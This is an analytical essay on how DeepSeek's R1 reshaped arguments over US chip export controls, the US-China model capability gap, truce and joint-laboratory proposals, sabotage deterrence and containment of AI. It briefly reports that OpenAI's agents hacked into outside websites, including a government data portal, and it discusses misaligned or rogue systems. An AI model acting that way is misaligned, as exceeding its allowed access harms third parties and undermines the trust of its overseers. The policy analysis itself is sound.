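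In early 2025 China could still legally buy the H20, a chip that is poor for training models but good for running them. RAND, the Foundation for American Innovation and Amodei all wanted to stop those sales. Running models had become more important with reasoning models, which do much of their computation when they answer and generate huge numbers of attempts while they learn. RAND added that the H20 undermined the December 2024 US restrictions on exports of high-bandwidth memory. Chips need this memory to run models quickly, and the H20 came with plenty of memory bandwidth. News of the restrictions had also got out in July, which gave Chinese companies about five months to stockpile.

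All this work falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. RAND wanted the bureau to hire people who understand chip hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described the bureau as enforcing the rules "from the barrel of a giant spreadsheet" and proposed a whistleblower programme and technology to verify where chips are. The foundation also wanted Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet. The House had passed the bill in 2024, but the Senate had not.

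The Foundation also asked for patience. The controls had taken full effect only in October 2023, and a new generation of chips takes two or three years to develop and deliver. Because the rules set a fixed performance threshold, each new generation widens the gap between the chips Americans can buy and those Chinese companies can buy. The Foundation predicted that the American lead in hardware would become "clear and compounding" as China's stockpiled chips aged.

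It was much less optimistic about controlling the models themselves. It predicted hundreds or thousands of open models at the level of GPT-4 and its successors, and said any safety regime that relied on licensing their release would probably fail. Although it supported strict chip controls, it agreed with the Journal's board, for a different reason, that government could not oversee the models.

### Scarcity, smuggling and rented chips

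Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) read the same events the other way. American companies had so much computing power, it argued, that they felt little pressure to use it well. DeepSeek's engineers could not fill buildings with the best chips, so they found ways to train efficiently, and the controls may therefore have accelerated Chinese AI. Brookings wanted the United States to outrun China through investment at home and light regulation. (Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which gain from light regulation, give unrestricted money to Brookings, which says that its donors do not influence its findings.)

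This has some technical support. Sebastian Elbaum, a technologist at the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that DeepSeek used low-level programming to cope with limited bandwidth, a problem it would not have had with the latest Nvidia hardware. Amodei insisted that the controls were not the main reason DeepSeek innovated, but Elbaum's explanation is more convincing for this one piece of engineering.

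The controls could have accelerated Chinese AI overall, though, only if Chinese engineers gained more in efficiency than they lost by having fewer chips, and Brookings does not estimate either. RAND replied that scarcity also limits how many experiments a company can run, and that start-ups with little computing power would be leading the field if scarcity produced better research. The Foundation for American Innovation granted that necessity had driven some of DeepSeek's tricks, but doubted that OpenAI or Meta would gain from giving up 90 per cent of their chips. It also quoted Liang as saying that DeepSeek's problem was the chip bans, not money. Roberts pointed out that Western companies could use DeepSeek's published methods with more and better chips.

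These replies do not answer a longer-term worry from Brookings, which expected China eventually to make leading chips of its own and then to have both the hardware and the efficient methods. How much this matters depends on when it happens. In his ChinaTalk interview, Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but he thought the critical period would be over by 2030 at the latest. RAND noted that Huawei's 910B chip was only 1.2 times better than its predecessor, while the industry's leaders were tripling performance with each generation. It also noted that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made hundreds of thousands of restricted chip components for Huawei, so the Chinese chips of the time were partly the result of failed enforcement.

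The other half of the Brookings case was that the controls could be evaded. There was an active black market in restricted chips, and a Chinese company could rent computing power in another country without owning any chips. Both points were true, but they are in tension with the argument from scarcity, because the more chips DeepSeek could smuggle or rent, the less its efficiency can have come from a shortage. Perhaps DeepSeek got enough chips to train a good model but too few to be wasteful, in which case the controls had some effect.

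Amodei's reply on smuggling was about scale. He thought the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. A smuggler can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and at the price he assumed for DeepSeek's chips, a million of them would cost about $20 billion. He also used DeepSeek's reported stock as evidence. Only about 10,000 of the 50,000 were H100s, which the United States had never allowed China to buy. The rest were H800s, presumably shipped before the 2023 ban, and H20s, which were still legal. If smuggling were easy, he reasoned, DeepSeek would have had nothing but H100s. (Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.)

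This is a fair inference if SemiAnalysis's numbers were right. But the H800s are as much evidence against the controls as for them, since for about a year the rules let China buy a chip nearly as good as the one they banned. Amodei's claim that the rules were "working and adapting" amounts to a claim that officials would close the next loophole faster.

He worried less about rented computing, because the owner of a data centre can cut a customer off at once, while a company that has its own chips can keep making models. He conceded that a customer keeps any model it has already trained, and that renting would eventually have to be stopped, at least on a large scale. The Foundation for American Innovation was more alarmed. H100 shipments to Singapore had jumped, and the country by then accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's projected revenue. The foundation linked the jump to Chinese companies'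 remote use of chips.

### How far behind Chinese models have been since

Amodei's estimate of 7 to 10 months was one competitor's view of one model. Three organisations have since measured the gap more systematically: Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* They look for an older model that did about as well as the new one and count the months between the two. Epoch and AISI compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the leading open models in these 2026 tests were Chinese, so the results are a reasonable guide. The table includes later estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

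| Source | Date of estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by training date | 7–10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, overall index | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
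| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber index | 6–7 months |

(GLM is a family of open models from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI.)

DeepSeek V4's measured ability depends heavily on the choice of test. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it eight months behind, level with GPT-5. V4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics contest. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI combined the results using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each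 task's difficulty together, giving the five fields equal weight. On that scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times V4's.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so a sceptic might question its choice of tests. CAISI says it fixed the list in advance. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* also found that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. The post warns that people running private tests often access Chinese models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings.

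Epoch's four-month estimate is also imprecise. Epoch measured the gap at eight points on its index, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The margins of error are wide as well. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, with an interval from below GPT-5's score to above GPT-5.5's.

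AISI tested only cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag had shortened by its tests. It cautioned that two closed models released in April 2026 had made unusually large jumps, which open models might not repeat. The Chinese model Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI based its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on a single test of 41 tasks, so that score is very uncertain.

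By autumn 2026, estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models varied widely. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's finding that the best Chinese model was 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench test, down from about 9 per cent in May. Later that autumn, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a different index, on which the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, and suggested that the gap might grow to nine months. That index had recently added tests on which Chinese models did poorly. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, observed in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations had consistently put China months behind while people kept describing it as catching up.

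### What the gap can reveal about the controls

A steady gap of four to eight months is compatible with almost every position in the dispute. China might have caught up without the controls, or it might have been months behind anyway, because following is easier than leading and the leaders keep moving. Nobody can tell which from the measurements, since they don't show how China would have done if it had been free to buy H100s.

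Amodei called early 2025 a "crossover point" at which several companies could temporarily make good reasoning models, and expected it to pass rapidly as everyone spent more. The Foundation for American Innovation expected a compounding lead in hardware. Neither effect was visible in the capability gap by the summer of 2026, when DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still within months of the frontier. But China hadn't pulled ahead either, as it might have if the controls had been speeding up its progress.

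Epoch AI's estimates of training computing give some support to both sides. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Kimi scored 148.2 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150. On Amodei's fourfold annual trend, a delay that short should roughly halve the computing needed. If the estimates are even approximately right, Moonshot cut it by much more than that, as Brookings would predict. But Moonshot also used far less computing than OpenAI, which is what the controls were supposed to achieve.

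Several American companies suspect Chinese laboratories of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones, but several of the leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. A model that learned partly from a better one would remain behind the one it copied. It also needs less computing power of its own, so its efficiency might owe little to the engineering that Brookings admired.

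Model scores also don't measure what Amodei cared about most, which was who would have millions of chips, both to train the most powerful systems and to run vast numbers of copies. A Chinese company could release a model six months behind the frontier and still lack the hardware to serve it widely. In that case the controls would be working as he intended, even if the model scored well on tests.

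The most direct evidence so far concerns rented computing, which Brookings had identified as a weakness. In 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on how data centres lend capacity to Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware, Asian data centres then had spare computing power, and Reuters reported that Zhipu had postponed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. If these reports are accurate, closing the loophole delayed a leading Chinese laboratory, which supports the Foundation for American Innovation's view of remote access over Amodei's more relaxed one. But American companies were tightening their defences against distillation in the same months, so a wider gap between American and Chinese models would not by itself show which measure had worked. DeepSeek is meanwhile trying to move to Huawei's chips. Comparing its next models with Zhipu's would be a better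 test of the chip rules, because both companies face the same obstacles to distillation.

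## The case for an agreement with China

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thought that having a closer rival was a reason for the United States to stop racing China. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, published in Lawfare on 5 March, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued that two countries competing for a powerful military technology gain more from a truce the more evenly matched they are. Writers who wanted fewer rules and those who wanted tighter chip controls mostly agreed that the United States was in a race and should respond to a closer rival by competing harder.

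Goldstein and Salib questioned both steps of the argument for racing. The first was that R1 showed China had drawn level with the United States. The second was that America therefore had to race harder, because the first country to build AI smarter than people would dominate the world, perhaps for good. They doubted the first step, citing Amodei's view that R1 was in line with the existing trend and pointing out that OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger model than the one R1 matched. They also mentioned OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-4o, though OpenAI had published no evidence for it. But their main objection was to the second step, and that objection is stronger if China really had caught up.

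### The footrace

Goldstein and Salib ask the reader to imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot dead. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at the starting line, should probably run, but one who starts level with the opponent should try to call the race off. Both runners would then survive, though without the money.

For countries, the prize is economic and military dominance. A truce is also more attractive than in the footrace, because both countries would still get the growth, science and medical treatments they expect from AI.

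Some illustrative payoffs, which are not Goldstein and Salib's own, show when a country should prefer a truce to racing. Suppose winning is worth +100 to a country, losing −200 and a truce +20. A country with a chance *p* of winning can expect 100*p* − 200(1 − *p*) from racing, or 300*p* − 200. This is more than the truce is worth only if *p* is above about 73 per cent. A country with a 90 per cent chance of winning expects +70 from racing and should race, while one with an even chance expects −50 and should prefer the truce.

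The two countries' chances of winning add up to 100 per cent, so both prefer the truce only while America's chance is between 27 and 73 per cent. Outside that range, the country more likely to win has no reason to accept. The chip controls Amodei supports are in effect an attempt to push America's chance above 73 per cent. Overconfidence could also prevent a deal. If each government put its own chance at 75 per cent, both would race, although at least one would be wrong.

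The result depends heavily on how bad losing is. A country that lost the AI race would still have its nuclear weapons, which might stop the winner from destroying it. If that made losing only −50, an even race would be worth +25, more than the truce. Goldstein and Salib's case for a truce holds only if losing is worse than −60. Three weeks later, in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), they asked whether very capable AI would break the nuclear deterrence that had kept the superpowers from war for 70 years.

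They also considered the objection that AI, unlike a running race, has no finishing line, so a bigger lead may bring a much bigger reward. In their example, AI that is 5 per cent better than the rival's captures an extra 5 per cent of world output, and AI that is 10 per cent better captures an extra 20 per cent. This could happen if AI sped up the growth that funds better AI. They described such a race as having "momentum", and agreed that a country should then race harder the further ahead it is. But when two countries are level, extra effort gains the least, and the rival can cancel that gain by matching the effort.

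This argument is only half convincing. In the example given, the first five points of advantage bring 5 per cent and the next five bring another 15, but a country can't gain the second five without the first. A government that plans ahead would therefore count some of the later reward as a reason to pursue the first five. The argument is right, though, that if a rival matches every investment, both countries end up poorer and neither gets ahead.

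### What happens if one side cheats

So far the comparison has been between a race and a truce that both sides keep, but a country could also agree to a truce and go on racing. With the same payoffs, that country would win and get +100, while the country that stopped would lose and get −200. If both race from level positions, each expects −50, as before.

| | China keeps the truce | China races |
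|---|---|---|
| **US keeps the truce** | +20 each | US −200, China +100 |
| **US races** | US +100, China −200 | −50 each |

If China keeps the truce, the United States gets +20 by keeping it too and +100 by racing. If China races, the United States gets −200 by keeping the truce and −50 by racing. Racing is the better choice in both cases, and the same is true for China. If both governments reason this way, each ends up with −50 when it could have had +20, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Comparing the competition to a footrace obscures this problem, because runners can see each other, while countries need some way to check whether the other is keeping the truce.

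The checking would not have to be perfect. Suppose each side has some chance of discovering the other's secret programme in time, and responds by joining a race that either side is equally likely to win. A cheat then gets −50 if the other side discovers the programme and +100 if it does not, so cheating is worth less than the truce once the chance of discovery is above about 53 per cent. If the cheat's head start gave it a 60 per cent chance of winning the race, the threshold would be 67 per cent.

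Goldstein and Salib thought this kind of checking was possible. They cited New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia cut their nuclear arsenals and verified each other's cuts. They expected the most powerful AI to need data centres too large to hide. They also thought inspectors could largely ignore lesser models, because the best ones matter most strategically.

New START is an awkward precedent, since its verification broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib admit this and conclude that the United States and China should also defuse their other quarrels, including the one over Taiwan. An AI agreement would then depend on progress with an even harder problem. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but they would learn less from counting data centres, because the same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. An inspector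 would need access to the inside of a data centre to know which.

The proposal for a joint laboratory is the stronger part of their answer. In the March article, they describe it as a cross between OpenAI and DeepSeek, with one American and one Chinese chief executive and equal control for the two governments. If the laboratory stayed at the frontier, both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would have a reason to attack before the other's lead became permanent.

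Goldstein and Salib (2025) developed the idea in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, published in Lawfare on 23 April. They did not simply propose disarmament because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up its civilian benefits, whereas one that gives up missiles can spend the money on housing or schools. Sharing a model is much cheaper, because copying it costs almost nothing. But a country could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

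The proposed laboratory, OpenSeek, is meant to be so good that no secret project could beat it. It would merge a leading laboratory from each country, hire the best researchers and receive both governments' AI investment. It would produce a separate version of each model for each country. The two countries would also have roughly equal shares of the chips that run the models, since a good model is of little use to a country that cannot run many copies.

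Suppose, in the example above, that a secret project had only a one in ten chance of beating the laboratory, and that a cheat whose project failed undiscovered still got +20. If nobody were checking, cheating would be slightly better than honesty, worth +28 rather than +20. But a chance of discovery of just over 10 per cent would be enough to deter cheating, compared with 53 per cent without the laboratory.

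DeepSeek's work gives a reason to doubt that a secret project would have only one chance in ten of succeeding. The training that turned V3 into R1 cost about a twentieth as much as V3 and greatly improved the model's mathematics. A government that had the joint laboratory's best model could copy it and try a similar extra stage in secret, on a cluster small enough to hide. Replying to a related point, Goldstein and Salib say that DeepSeek's methods would give far better results on a massive cluster. That is probably true, but a cheating government may only need a model somewhat better than the one both sides have. If the secret project's chance of success were one in two, deterring it would take a 36 per cent chance of discovery.

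The laboratory would also have to stay ahead of every private company in both countries. Goldstein and Salib count four American companies at the frontier. They do not explain how the governments would keep those companies behind OpenSeek, or why Washington would agree to equal computing power when its export controls exist to prevent that.

They add that a race would tempt each side to spend less on controlling its systems, and that a misaligned system could gain a military advantage over everyone. This risk might reduce the need for inspectors. If a disaster from building the most powerful AI were worth −200 to the builder, racing against a country that had stopped would no longer be worthwhile once the chance of disaster passed about 27 per cent. Each government would then prefer to keep the truce as long as it expected the other to do so.

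Babic and Wong (2026), writing in Fortune, compared the competition between the United States and China to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together and each will settle for a hare if he doubts the other. They started from the observation that one country's use of an AI model does not prevent another's, since anyone can run DeepSeek's. They rejected the comparison with two teenagers driving at a cliff, in which each wants the other to swerve first. Cooperation is much easier to reach in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. But the model applies only if both governments believe that winning alone would be worth less than a truce, and the politicians who talk most about the race believe the opposite.

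### Deterrence by sabotage

The day after Goldstein and Salib's first article, TIME published *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which proposes a way to restrain both countries without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, open their article with R1, which they call a sign of a "dangerous inflection point".

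Hendrycks and Schmidt argue that if China were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people in almost every field, the United States would see a threat to its survival whether or not China could control the system. It might then threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. China would respond the same way if the United States were about to succeed. If both governments understand this, neither will try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and Schmidt call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

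Hendrycks and Schmidt make the full argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a longer paper with Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. The paper describes a range of attacks, from quietly spoiling a training run to destroying a data centre. It recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres far from cities. It also suggests how AI might undo nuclear deterrence, for example by revealing the positions of submarines and mobile launchers. If that happened, losing the race could be nearly as bad as the footrace comparison suggests.

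As Fortune (2025) reported, they oppose a government crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, because other countries would act against it. Sabotage removes the +100 payoff that makes cheating attractive, without requiring either government to trust the other.

Deterrence through threats of sabotage still requires each government to know what the other is doing. Hendrycks and Schmidt rely on espionage for this, but spies would have as much trouble as inspectors detecting a small training run. The governments would also need to agree on when a project has gone too far. Companies improve their models every few months, and no single event like a nuclear test marks the arrival of superintelligence. A mistake could lead to an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Goldstein and Salib noted in April that experts disagreed sharply about whether such an attack could avoid a full-scale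 war. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the proposal, discusses red lines but starts from the same premise, that states have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage.

The TIME article is also inconsistent about its goal. Hendrycks and Schmidt present MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage", and they recommend tighter chip controls and more American chipmaking. By their own reasoning, though, an American lead that brought superintelligence close would provoke Chinese sabotage. Perhaps they want America to lead in ordinary AI while no country builds superintelligence, but the chips that secured that lead would also bring America to the verge of superintelligence first.

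Both proposals therefore require a way to monitor what happens inside data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists "transparency into datacenters" among the conditions for keeping deterrence stable, and Goldstein and Salib wanted a treaty to provide something similar.

### Interdependence

Other writers concluded from DeepSeek that the two countries already depended on each other. Prospect's *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025), a column of 25 March by an academic at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, called DeepSeek a "tech pundit's Rorschach test", because commentators saw their own worldviews in it. The columnist admitted to doing the same, and saw DeepSeek as a sign that economic nationalism had failed.

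American engineers design Nvidia's chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and China produces much of the gallium and germanium that chipmaking requires. The research is international too. The column's example is reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that DeepSeek used for R1. Andrew Barto, in Massachusetts, and Richard Sutton, in Alberta, had just won a major computing prize for their work on it. The columnist mainly criticized President Trump, arguing that his cuts to university grants and hostility to foreign students threatened what had made America strong in research.

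Brian Wong made a similar case in the South China Morning Post. In *DeepSeek success shouldn't be seen as a win for China*, he argued that Chinese and American scientists had much to gain from sharing research, despite the security concerns of hawks on both sides. Wong later wrote the stag-hunt article with Boris Babic.

This is a fair description of how people develop AI, but interdependence also lets each government withhold something the other needs, as America has done with chips and China with minerals. The supply of the gallium and germanium in the Prospect column's example was again uncertain in November 2026, because China's suspension of its ban on exporting them to the United States was about to expire.

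### Thomas Friedman's columns

Thomas Friedman, the foreign affairs columnist of the New York Times, argued for an agreement more persistently than any other columnist discussed here, and he began before R1. In *What I Learned Most From My Trip to China* (2024), he named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three great challenges that only the United States and China, working together, could manage. He wanted them to agree on rules for AI that the rest of the world would have to follow. He pointed to a statement that President Biden and Xi Jinping had made in Peru that November, after months of negotiation, affirming in 17 words that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

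Friedman returned to China the next spring. His column *I Just Saw the Future. It Was Not in America* (2025), published on 2 April, described Huawei's vast new research campus near Shanghai and a country putting AI into everything it manufactured. He cited DeepSeek, built "with far fewer specialized U.S. chips", as evidence of Chinese strength. An American consultant told him DeepSeek should not have been a surprise.

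In this column, Friedman wanted Chinese companies to license their technology to American ones or build factories in America in 50-50 ventures, which would have to buy more and more of their parts locally. The plan would have reversed the arrangement that had made China rich in the 1990s. He did not propose an agreement on AI, although the column appeared less than three months after R1.

In September, Friedman argued in *The one danger that should unite the US and China* that AI would soon be inside so many products that trade would collapse unless buyers could trust them. He asked whether an American would accept the world's best artificial hip if Chinese AI ran it. In March, he had told economists in Beijing about a nightmare in which America could sell China only soybeans and China could sell America only soy sauce.

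He proposed a "trust adjudicator", software inside every AI system that would check each action before the system carried it out. It would apply the laws of the country concerned or, where no law applied, widely shared principles such as honesty and respect for life. Three working groups would handle the technology, the law and the diplomacy, as in nuclear arms control. Countries that wanted to trade with the two powers would have to use the same system.

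The incentive is the best part of this plan. A country that refused the adjudicator would lose its customers, so the plan would not depend entirely on goodwill. But it would not reveal a secret military model, which has no customers. The adjudicator would also have to judge human values reliably, and engineers who knew how to build one that did would already have solved much of the problem Friedman wanted it to solve. The evidence that they could build one was an experiment in which his adviser, Craig Mundie, and some colleagues had trained a language model on 200 fables. Using local law as the first filter would cause trouble too, since Chinese law already makes DeepSeek's chatbot avoid the subject of Taiwan. Friedman acknowledged that the whole project might be impossible.

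By May 2026, a week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Friedman was making a narrower proposal. His New York Times column *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026) warned that the newest AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI could let a few people with a laptop attack a country's infrastructure. He wanted the two governments to build defences together with seven companies, including DeepSeek. He compared the threat to the Soviet Union, the common enemy that had brought Nixon and Mao together in 1972.

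An agreement against criminals and terrorists is easier to keep than a truce, because each country benefits from better defences even if the other cheats. But both governments use similar tools against each other. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* judged that neither was likely to give up its ability to mount AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Friedman credits Mundie, not DeepSeek, with his view. Mundie is a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, and the two had been talking for 20 years. Friedman's September 2025 column does not mention DeepSeek, and the one from May 2026 mentions it only in a list. R1 seems to have increased his respect for Chinese industry, but he had called for joint rules a month before its release.

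### What the two governments did

In September 2026 the two governments took up a small part of this agenda. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later, Xi visited Washington, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that he and Trump agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue, while the White House preferred the term "super intelligence", which Trump uses for AI.

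The channel is for emergencies. OpenAI had admitted that its agents hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who feared that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, neither government would know how to assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

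Trump and Xi discussed AI again within the deadline, on 19 November in Shenzhen. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue there and share methods for testing advanced models. It is less clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue or whether the leaders' roughly hour-long meeting was the exchange. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

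Bessent described the most specific result the next day. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes further than the Biden-Xi statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more generally that Xi wanted the countries to keep AI under human control. Outsiders could hardly verify either promise, because they can't see whether a human or a program made a decision inside a command centre.

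None of this is the truce Goldstein and Salib proposed. A hotline does not require either country to slow down, so neither gains much by cheating on it. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions again days before the Shenzhen meeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump felt free to approve the talks because Trump was confident that America was ahead, whereas Goldstein and Salib had expected pressure to cooperate to come from a rival catching up.

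## The case that the race was the wrong subject

Several writers thought R1 mattered less for the contest with China than for American companies and for ordinary people who would have to live with cheap AI. One of them, Zeynep Tufekci, emphasized in the New York Times on 5 February 2025 that a truce between Washington and Beijing would do nothing about a model that people everywhere had already downloaded. The writers disagreed about much else, including whether there was a race at all.

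### Tufekci on containment

Tufekci wrote that R1 had exposed America's approach to AI safety and regulation as "largely nonsense". She was attacking containment, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, and her main example was the chip controls. She thought containment could never have worked, and that the industry had talked "out-of-touch leaders" into it because companies wanted the government to cripple their competitors.

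She contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, where she thought containment had clearly had an effect. Governments restricted access to enriched uranium, monitored certain scientists and inspected laboratories and military bases. But only a few specialists could have developed a bomb, whereas the core idea behind today's AI dates from the 1940s and became practical once large datasets and fast processors were available. People can also copy a trained model as often as they like, while each bomb needs its own steel and fissile material.

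Amar Bhide (2025), a professor of health policy at Columbia University, cited nuclear weapons to argue the opposite that same week. If export controls could keep military technology from hostile governments, he wrote, nobody would still be worrying about North Korea or Iran. The two views can be reconciled, since controls on nuclear material slowed the spread of weapons without stopping North Korea, and a similar delay may be the most that controls on AI can achieve.

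R1 is weaker evidence against containment than Tufekci suggested. The model spread because DeepSeek chose to publish its weights. OpenAI kept the weights of o1 private, so nobody could put it on a USB stick. Tufekci says that developing a new model is very expensive and that companies like OpenAI kept their weights to themselves. A company can control a particular model as long as it prevents leaks and theft, but it can't stop a competitor from building one just as good.

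How much of Tufekci's argument holds depends on how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Most of the 2026 estimates put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. As Tufekci says, a government could not permanently deny the rest of the world an AI capability, but it might get half a year to prepare. Half a year's warning of what the next open models could do would help America harden its computer networks, which she wanted because AI would make hacking easier.

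Chips are also more like uranium than her comparison implies. Few companies can make the best ones, and running a copied model takes chips too. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each it takes up about 670 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory. Some of the smaller distilled models run on a laptop, but they are less capable.

Her argument doesn't fully support her conclusion about safety rules. She treats Biden's 2023 executive order as part of the same effort as the chip controls. The order asked developers for notice and test results, and officials can use both even if they expect the model to spread.

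Tufekci also told readers to stop "fantasizing" about a future rogue AI and to think about how companies and governments could use existing systems to entrench their power, erode rights and worsen inequality. She mocked Biden for taking the threat more seriously after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. Parmy Olson had complained in 2023 that such fears distracted from present problems. But Tufekci offers no reason to think that a rogue system is impossible or even far off. If she is right that models will inevitably spread, misalignment becomes more worrying, because nobody could recall a misaligned model once its weights were out. "Fantasizing" also looks like a poor choice of word after OpenAI admitted in 2026 that its agents had hacked into outside websites, although this was far less serious than what happens in the film.

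Tufekci's argument about the present was stronger. She thought the world had already reached a different AGI, "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence", which is fast, cheap and useful for many purposes. People in the industry often describe the usual AGI, artificial general intelligence that reaches human level, as the real turning point, which implies that everything before it is only preparation. But by February 2025, a fraudster or a secret police force could get a free model that was good enough to do a lot of damage.

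### Mystique and groupthink

Kenan Malik thought R1's biggest effect might be to strip AI of its mystique. In his account, Silicon Valley had presented the technology as a miracle and men like Elon Musk and Sam Altman as prophets because its business model depended on hype, which brought in billions of dollars of investment and political influence, including a seat at Trump's inauguration. Then DeepSeek, a company backed by a hedge fund, built a comparable chatbot for much less.

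Malik lists several predictions he considers fantasies. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any human" by the end of 2025. Almost a decade earlier, Geoffrey Hinton had urged countries to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. Malik also includes Altman's suggestion that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, which has proved much more accurate. By May 2026, Thomas Friedman was writing about what the newest agents could do to a country's infrastructure.

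R1 supports only part of this argument. It showed that the ability to build a leading model was less rare than many people had believed. It did not show how capable such models could become, and a cheaper method lets more companies try to find out. Companies have a financial reason to publicise their predictions whether or not they turn out to be right, so readers can't tell from that motive alone which ones are wrong.

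To show that R1 was as flawed as its rivals, Malik cited an audit by NewsGuard, which rates news websites. DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims in response to 30 per cent of questions and gave no answer to 53 per cent. The averages for ten leading chatbots were 40 and 22 per cent. If the categories don't overlap, DeepSeek's chatbot was wrong on about 64 per cent of the questions it answered, compared with about 51 per cent for the others. That would make it less reliable than its rivals on this test, with a lower overall rate of false claims only because it refused to answer so often.

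In *DeepSeek has exposed America's AI fiction*, published in the New Statesman, Will Dunn (2025) applied similar doubts to the stock market. He began with the old tale that NASA spent millions on a pen that could write in space while the Soviets took pencils. The tale is false, since a private businessman developed the pen and sold it to NASA, and pencil shavings are a fire hazard in a spacecraft. Dunn thought that the story behind American technology companies' share prices had also stopped being convincing. The popular story of DeepSeek's $6 million model is just as neat and deserves the same caution.

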